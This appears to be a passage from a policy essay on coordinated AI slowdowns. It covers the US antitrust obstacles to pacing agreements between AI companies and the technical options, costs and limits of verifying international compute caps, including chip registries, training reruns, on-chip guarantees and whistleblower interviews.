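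Even without new laws, companies answer to governments in ways that states do not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both actions concern past conduct and may make companies more careful, but they do not set how fast any company develops AI.

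The United States cannot use domestic law to audit a laboratory in China. In Gan's two-country model, a foreign follower overtakes a country that slows down after about 14 months, and the AI Futures Project has objected to Amodei's essay on similar grounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Amodei rarely mentions international coordination. He supports three bills to tighten export restrictions on technology such as advanced chips, which would slow foreign competitors rather than bring them into an agreement.

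Successful cartels have protected their members by raising barriers to entry. An export control that gives an AI slowdown more time similarly protects the companies that are slowing down from competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the members of an AI agreement care more about the slowdown or the protection, and the suspicion that they mainly want protection dominates the argument over competition law.

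### When restraint is illegal

American competition law can make an agreement between AI companies unlawful even if every company would comply with it. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including those that simply restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and that even a compelling safety justification would then probably not make it lawful. An agreement to slow down together is therefore much riskier legally than joint safety research by companies that set their own schedules.

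In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of professional engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1936, the Court had ruled against the Sugar Institute, holding that refiners could announce their prices in advance but could not act together to make one another keep to them. Likewise, an AI company can choose its own pace of development, but a pact that holds its competitors to theirs could violate antitrust law.

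The law also restricts the information that companies would use for monitoring. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where a 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. It suggests roughly this division.

| Closer to lawful threat-sharing | Closer to the competitive line |
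|---|---|
| Signs of attack or misuse | What models can do |
| Weaknesses in models | When companies will release them |
| Incident reports | Investment in training |
| Defensive techniques | The pace of development |

The right-hand column closely matches what a company would want to know about its rivals under a pacing agreement. Companies would therefore take on legal risk by exchanging the information they need to check restraint, while the lowest-risk exchanges would be of little use. Sharing information through an intermediary doesn't automatically remove that risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that American appeals courts, in recent cases about price-setting software, have asked whether the software pools competitors' private information. In the European Union, enforcers can pursue an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. An evaluator that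 only certified compliance would face less legal risk than one that circulated each company's training plans, but no court has considered either arrangement.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He may well be right about that, but the antitrust risk lies in agreeing to slow down.

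Other critics are harsher. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the technology's rules under a waiver.

Antitrust guidance for AI companies is more likely than an exemption. In September, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still wanted guidance, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One of them observed that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would give companies only limited protection, because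 it limits what the agencies do, and private parties and states could still sue.

A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid most of this. Companies that each obey a statutory limit are not conspiring, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits. If they meant it, a statute was the safest thing to ask for and the most likely to bind their rivals.

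### Research that no customer sees

Stigler's method can detect secret price cuts because a cut is worthless until it reaches customers, and customers who switch firms reduce a rival's sales. A laboratory can benefit from a secret training run without any customers, by using the new model internally to write code and run experiments. Its competitors will lose no business until it releases something.

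That can take months even when nobody is cheating. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. A laboratory that hid a model for that long could use up most or all of the few months that separate the leading companies before any customer noticed. The lysine producers compared sales every month, but AI companies that watched only one another's products would often learn of a violation after the violator had benefited from it.

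Research leaves other traces in chip purchases, electricity use and the memories of the people who do it. Companies differ most from states in the last of these, because researchers change employers often and many worry about what they are building. An insider exposed the lysine cartel, and since the 1990s American prosecutors have encouraged others to come forward by not prosecuting the first cartel member to confess. A law on AI could offer similar protection to employees and companies that report a hidden training run. Talking to an unhappy engineer may be the cheapest monitoring available, so OpenAI's limits on whom its assessors may talk to are more serious than they look.

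The lysine cartel's remedy for overselling would be harder for AI companies to copy. A lysine producer that had sold too much could make up for it at the end of the year by buying the same amount from its rivals. An AI company that had used too much compute could perhaps pause training for the next quarter, but it would keep what it had learned. Sharing that knowledge with the other members would remove its advantage over them, but would also put all of them further ahead than the agreement had allowed.

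## Engineering evidence: what it would take to verify limits on AI

Suppose the United States and China agree that anyone who trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must declare the run in advance and let inspectors monitor it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take about 32,000 of them three months. At $30,000 a chip, the hardware would cost nearly $1 billion. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the electricity use of one H100 with that of an average home, so the cluster would draw as much power as a town.

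Inspectors would have to establish how many chips exist, where they are, what they computed, and whether anyone runs an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work in a similar way and warns that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest step, because a government hiding a run would choose the step where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten at three of the steps but only one time in five at the fourth, the chance of detection is one in five, and spending more on the first three would not raise it.

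Researchers worked out the main ideas in 2023. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and that developers keep records showing how they produced it. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that verifying AI rules could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties has been, but only if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without learning its owner's secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly once leaders wanted an agreement.

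*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorted ten methods by how much they require of the suspected country. Some need little or no access, some need the country's permission, and some need rules about the chips.

### Counting chips and finding them

New chips should be the easiest to count. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processing component of all advanced AI chips, though he calls the claim speculative. Inspectors posted there could enter each departing chip's serial number, owner and destination in a registry. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar oversight for the plants that would make their proposed verification hardware, with one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. A round-the-clock post takes about five people, so two blocs watching three chip factories this way would need about 30.

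Chips already in use are harder to track, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. However, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies own most of the computing power. Inspectors could start at those companies' data centres at once, with the low-technology visits that Scher and Thiergart describe. Alternatively, chips could report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require this feature in advanced American chips to stop smuggling, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025).

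Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If the world has 20 million AI chips, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, the 32,000 needed for a forbidden run are 0.16 per cent of them. If that many had been moved, checking about 1,900 chips chosen at random from the registry would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing from its registered location. Even if each check required a separate visit at $60,000, the cost of an INF inspection, the total would be $114 million, and in practice one visit could cover hundreds of chips. The calculation assumes that the registry is complete, that inspectors can reach any chip they pick, and that nobody can copy a serial number onto another chip.

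A registry shows who owns chips and where they are, which gives a rival a list of possible targets. Baker's nuclear history is somewhat reassuring on this point, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The registry reveals nothing about models or methods, so most of the risk from disclosure comes later, when inspectors ask what the chips have been used for.

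### What did the chips compute?

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. An inspector visiting a data centre the day after a forbidden run sees the same racks as before, so verification has to rely on evidence recorded during the run.

The most developed idea is to rerun part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the first copy and check whether it produces the second. Suppose a developer divides its records into 1,000 intervals and 50 of them are false. Rerunning 60 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. For the 10²⁶ run, that would take about 1,900 chips,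 worth roughly $57 million, running for three months. If only 10 intervals were false, inspectors would have to rerun about 260, or a quarter of the run, for the same confidence.

The method is not ready. Repeated runs on AI chips don't always give identical results, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists better tests for fabricated records as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors may also not have chips of the same kind that they can trust. One specialist interviewed for the paper thought that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computing, which rules it out except for very small samples.

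Rerunning also confirms only that the developer did the work it declared. Inspectors could check that the chips did nothing else by comparing readings from power meters and other simple sensors with the declared computing. These sensors reveal little about models or customers, and engineers could add them to existing data centres, but they are imprecise. If the estimate for a site with 320,000 chips can be wrong by 10 per cent, the margin of error is 32,000 chips, as many as the entire forbidden run would use.

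Recording the traffic between chips would be more precise. Inspectors would fit devices that log a random sample of the data sent between servers or individual chips, and check whether it matches the declared work. The strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign the networking equipment around the chips, and may need one device for every chip. These devices have access to code and data, so states would have to examine each other's device designs and limit what the devices can send out.

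Scher describes a blunter method that reveals much less, which is to cap the data traffic between small groups of chips. The cap would make large training runs very inefficient, because chips training one model together exchange huge amounts of data. It would not stop ordinary use, since chips answering customers' questions need little contact outside their own group. The cap would work less well if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections, and Scher treats this as an open question.

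### A data centre that neither side controls

Rerunning training exposes the developer's code, data and model, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing it in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

The scheme depends on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it produces the same string. While a developer's data centre runs, its hardware would issue commitments to the code, data and models involved. The developer would later bring the files to the neutral data centre, where checking them against the commitments would reveal any alteration. The inspectors' tests would then run on the files, and only the result would leave the building.

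*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits responsibility for security between the two sides. The inspected state controls what leaves the building and supervises how the computers are used, so it can be sure that a test meant to return a pass or a fail returns nothing more. The inspecting state supplies and secures the computers, so it can be sure that they run its tests faithfully. Letting each side guard against what it fears seems more realistic than expecting either to trust a neutral third party.

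Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no real system would be perfect, and that the version using new network hardware leaves "many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost, and time involved". They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices that sit outside the AI chips could be ready much sooner, taking as little as several months to design, build and install, because older and simpler factories can make them. The two estimates are compatible because a working device is only one part of a system that two hostile governments would accept.

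Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need for a shared building, because a developer could use one to prove that a model met a standard without revealing anything else about it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that these proofs currently need so much computing that they suit only narrow uses in AI.

### Building the check into the chip

The best source of evidence about what a chip computed is the chip itself. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, a security feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. With further development, chips could also sign a record of every model they train.

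In Aarne and Petrie's proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees, a separate processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out, and could block a computation that broke the rules. For example, it could stop a training run at an agreed size, or block one until the developer had completed required safety tests. Most checking would happen inside the case, so the owner would not have to send records to a rival. Ammann, who helped write the series of reports proposing this hardware, argues that prevention is necessary because a penalty after a catastrophe may come too late.

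Governments would have to trust the chips, and the security record of such hardware is not encouraging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of security hardware. Those products were meant for commercial customers, whereas hardware used to verify a treaty would have to withstand an intelligence service that owned the chips and could work on them for years. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Harack and colleagues add that no one can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

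Aarne and Petrie would therefore give up a sample of finished devices for testing. If inspectors test one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If there are 32,000 compromised devices, enough for the forbidden run, they are almost certain to catch one. Sampling gives very little protection against a single compromised device, which Aarne and Petrie think might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

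If the two blocs cannot agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and a device would work only when both processors produced the same result. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an example, that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost to 10 per cent. For 4 million chips at $30,000 each, the security hardware would then cost $12 billion instead of $6 billion.

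Harack and colleagues expect that after engineers finish a new on-chip mechanism, factories would need several years to make enough chips with it to cover a meaningful share of the world's computing. Governments would therefore have to wait longest for these chips, which would reveal the most to inspectors and the least to spies.

### Asking the people who work there

Governments could use employees' knowledge much sooner. They could protect and pay people who report violations, give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, and interview engineers about what their company has been training. None of this requires new technology. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect some secrets.

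A large training run involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation (an invented figure), a secret project with 287 people would have about a 6 per cent chance of staying secret. The chance would be about 43 per cent with 85 people, the number OpenAI called core contributors to GPT-4, and about 90 per cent with ten.

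Nobody knows the true figure. A state can also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so their decisions would not be independent. Harack and colleagues would not rely on such methods alone. But an employee might also know about tampering with a meter or a chip, so interviews make the technical checks harder to defeat. Interviews are a good first stage for an agreement that has to start in less than five years.

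### Sites that nobody declared

A cluster of 32,000 chips is difficult to hide from satellites, and companies usually advertise their large data centres. Intelligence agencies could look for any others, and a treaty could allow challenge inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

The cost of verification depends mostly on how small a cluster the rule has to cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with clusters of thousands of chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would cover much smaller ones. In Scher's 2025 account of the draft, countries would have to place clusters equivalent to more than about eight H100s, worth $200,000–300,000, under monitoring. Dividing the world's 20 million chips into clusters of 32,000 would create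 625 sites to monitor, while dividing them into clusters of eight would create 2.5 million.

Eight H100s would need almost a thousand years for the 10²⁶ run, but the low threshold may still be justified because MIRI also wants to ban much smaller runs, and small clusters might be able to train a model together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over many sites will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. The treaty would reduce the number of sites by moving chips into facilities that inspectors can watch, but some owners might not hand theirs over. Scher hopes that companies will obey their own country's law and that some employees will report those that don't, but he concedes that other countries would struggle to confirm this.

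The treaty would also ban research on more efficient AI methods, because otherwise progress would continue on whatever chips remained. Scher calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. People can do this research in a small office on ordinary computers, and no registry would record it.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence by ten years but allow much more AI development than MIRI would. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that even a slowed AI industry could let the economy double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He also wants AI development to be radically transparent. A government that accepts this has less need for neutral data centres and sealed processors, because it has already agreed to reveal many of the secrets they protect. This makes the engineering easier, though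 it probably also makes governments harder to persuade to sign.

Plan A's target of covering 99 per cent of the world's computing would also leave room for violations. Of 20 million chips, 200,000 would remain uncovered, enough for six forbidden runs at once if somebody could bring them together. Inspectors would still need good evidence that those chips were scattered among small owners.

### What has anyone tested?

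Trials so far have covered small parts of such a system, including the six narrow tasks that Daley cites and the Gemini evaluation, which had low computing overhead. The UK AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to test whether evaluators can examine a model without seeing its owner's secrets.

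These results suggest that minimal disclosure need not slow computing much when everyone cooperates. They don't show how well the same tools would work against a state trying to defeat them, or across hundreds of thousands of chips. Low overhead in one evaluation is also weak evidence of how burdensome it would be to require developers to store years of training records.

The gap reflects how little money the work has attracted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found in early 2025 that most of the research problems it listed were receiving little or no attention. Commercial security research usually assumes that at least the chip designer or the cloud provider is honest, but under a treaty a government might direct both to deceive the inspectors.

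### The bill

The published estimates of money and preparation time come from different proposals.

| What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Grants for research on hardware guarantees, 2024 | $4.1 million |
| Grants expected for hardware mechanisms, announced 2025 | $2–10 million |
| Replacing 4 million H100s with insecure features | $120 billion |
| Sensors or network devices | up to one per chip, with no price given |
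| Time before inspectors could start counting chips | none |
| Time to build and install devices outside the chips | perhaps several months |
| Time before states could verify rules on data-centre computing | up to five years of serious effort |
| Time for new on-chip mechanisms to spread | several years |

These figures cannot be added up to give a reliable total because they leave out inspectors' salaries, the neutral data centre, the price of the sensors and any production lost during inspections. Some are also alternatives, since a government that relied on sensors would not have to replace its chips. The figure of 30 staff at three chip factories is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from Aarne and Petrie's suggestion, and data-centre inspections would need many more people.

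Planned investment in AI gives some sense of scale. Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in January 2025, has a headline budget of $500 billion, though actual spending has lagged well behind that.

- Replacing 4 million chips: 120 ÷ 500 = 24 per cent of Stargate's budget.
- Security hardware at 10 per cent of the cost of those chips: 12 ÷ 500 = 2.4 per cent.
- The 1,900 random chip checks at $60,000 each: 0.114 ÷ 500 = 0.02 per cent.
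- All the research grants in the table, at most $14.1 million: 0.0141 ÷ 500 = 0.003 per cent.

Counting chips is cheap, and security hardware would add a noticeable but bearable cost to new chips. But replacing all 20 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, more than Stargate. An agreement that only works if every chip is secure would therefore be extremely expensive to start this year. It would be much cheaper if manufacturers had built in the security features from the beginning.

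AI spending is also only a rough proxy for what a government gains from an agreement. The participation condition depends on that gain, so these prices cannot test Gan's monitoring cost.

### Why the cost will change

Inspectors who check chips at random have to check about 3N/k of them to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that k are missing from a world stock of N. That number rises as the world stock grows and as a violation requires fewer chips. More efficient training methods reduce the number of chips a violation requires, because they lower the computing needed for a model of a given ability.

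If the stock of chips doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI expected, and better methods halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous model over the same period, the number of checks needed quadruples every nine months.

| Time from the start | Chips in the world | Chips a violation needs | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 32,000 | about 1,900 |
| 9 months | 40 million | 16,000 | 7,500 |
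| 18 months | 80 million | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 years | 320 million | 2,000 | 480,000 |

By the end, a violation would need little more power than a village uses, so satellites would also be less useful for detecting it. The rate at which methods improve is invented, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes without it that a limit on a fixed amount of computing probably cannot hold indefinitely, and that verification can at best provide time to prepare defences. Governments could gain more time by restricting the production of chips or the large experiments that lead to better methods. MIRI's proposed ban on research is an extreme version of the second option.

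Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. A rule that covers only training runs would miss this gain, so inspectors would also have to check what models do for their users. They could rerun a sample of that work in much the same way, but the records would contain customers' private data and, in some data centres, military and intelligence work. Scher accepts that an agreement that bans only large training runs is no longer enough if someone has already trained a dangerous model.

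Inspectors would find it hard to decide how often to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency can estimate how long a country would take to make enough material for one bomb, and schedule its inspections accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that there is no comparable science for predicting when more computing will produce a dangerous ability.

Automation, by contrast, could make inspections less burdensome, at least at first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could have AI agents search a company's records and flag possible violations for people to examine. This could reduce staff costs and perhaps reveal less confidential information, because operators can wipe an AI agent's memory after an inspection but not a human inspector's. Both governments would have to trust the agent, however, so the inspected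 company's own agent would be a poor choice.

Automation could also leave inspectors with fewer people to interview. If AI systems did most of the engineering, a secret project might need ten employees instead of several hundred, and in the example above its chance of staying secret would rise from 6 to 90 per cent. A government that relied on interviews in the first years of an agreement would have to replace them with hardware before automation reached that point.

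### Can anyone count a general-purpose technology?

Some critics think the whole effort rests on a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in Fairfax, Virginia, argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that inspectors cannot usefully check computing time, models or engineering talent. (A note at the end of the article explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that the authors edited it.)

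Nobody can count the uses of an AI model, so a treaty that allowed legal briefs and banned phishing would be practically impossible to verify by inspecting the machines. The rule in this section instead limits the computing used to train a model, whatever its later use, and large amounts of computing need thousands of physical chips. The United Nations paper also calls computing power measurable and, unlike data and algorithms, hard to copy.

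Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also assumes that governments can keep track of chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, including those "already in the wild", and to close off access through cloud services. They give good evidence that current controls leak. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly went to undisclosed destinations, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through the cloud. Smuggled servers are also a serious problem for a registry, which is a reason to start registering chips at the factory. Cloud access is less of a problem for a declaration rule, because the data centre's owner would have to report a large run regardless of who paid for it.

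They could answer that export controls still do some good when they leak, whereas an agreement might leave an honest country behind a cheating one. That depends on how many chips are smuggled. A few thousand would not be enough for the 10²⁶ run today, but under the assumptions in the table above, they would be enough within three years.

Their objection is strongest against limits on military uses. A drone or a command post may need only a few chips, and the armed forces will not let a rival study how they use them. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification at data centres, think detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons can barely be verified today and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious work.
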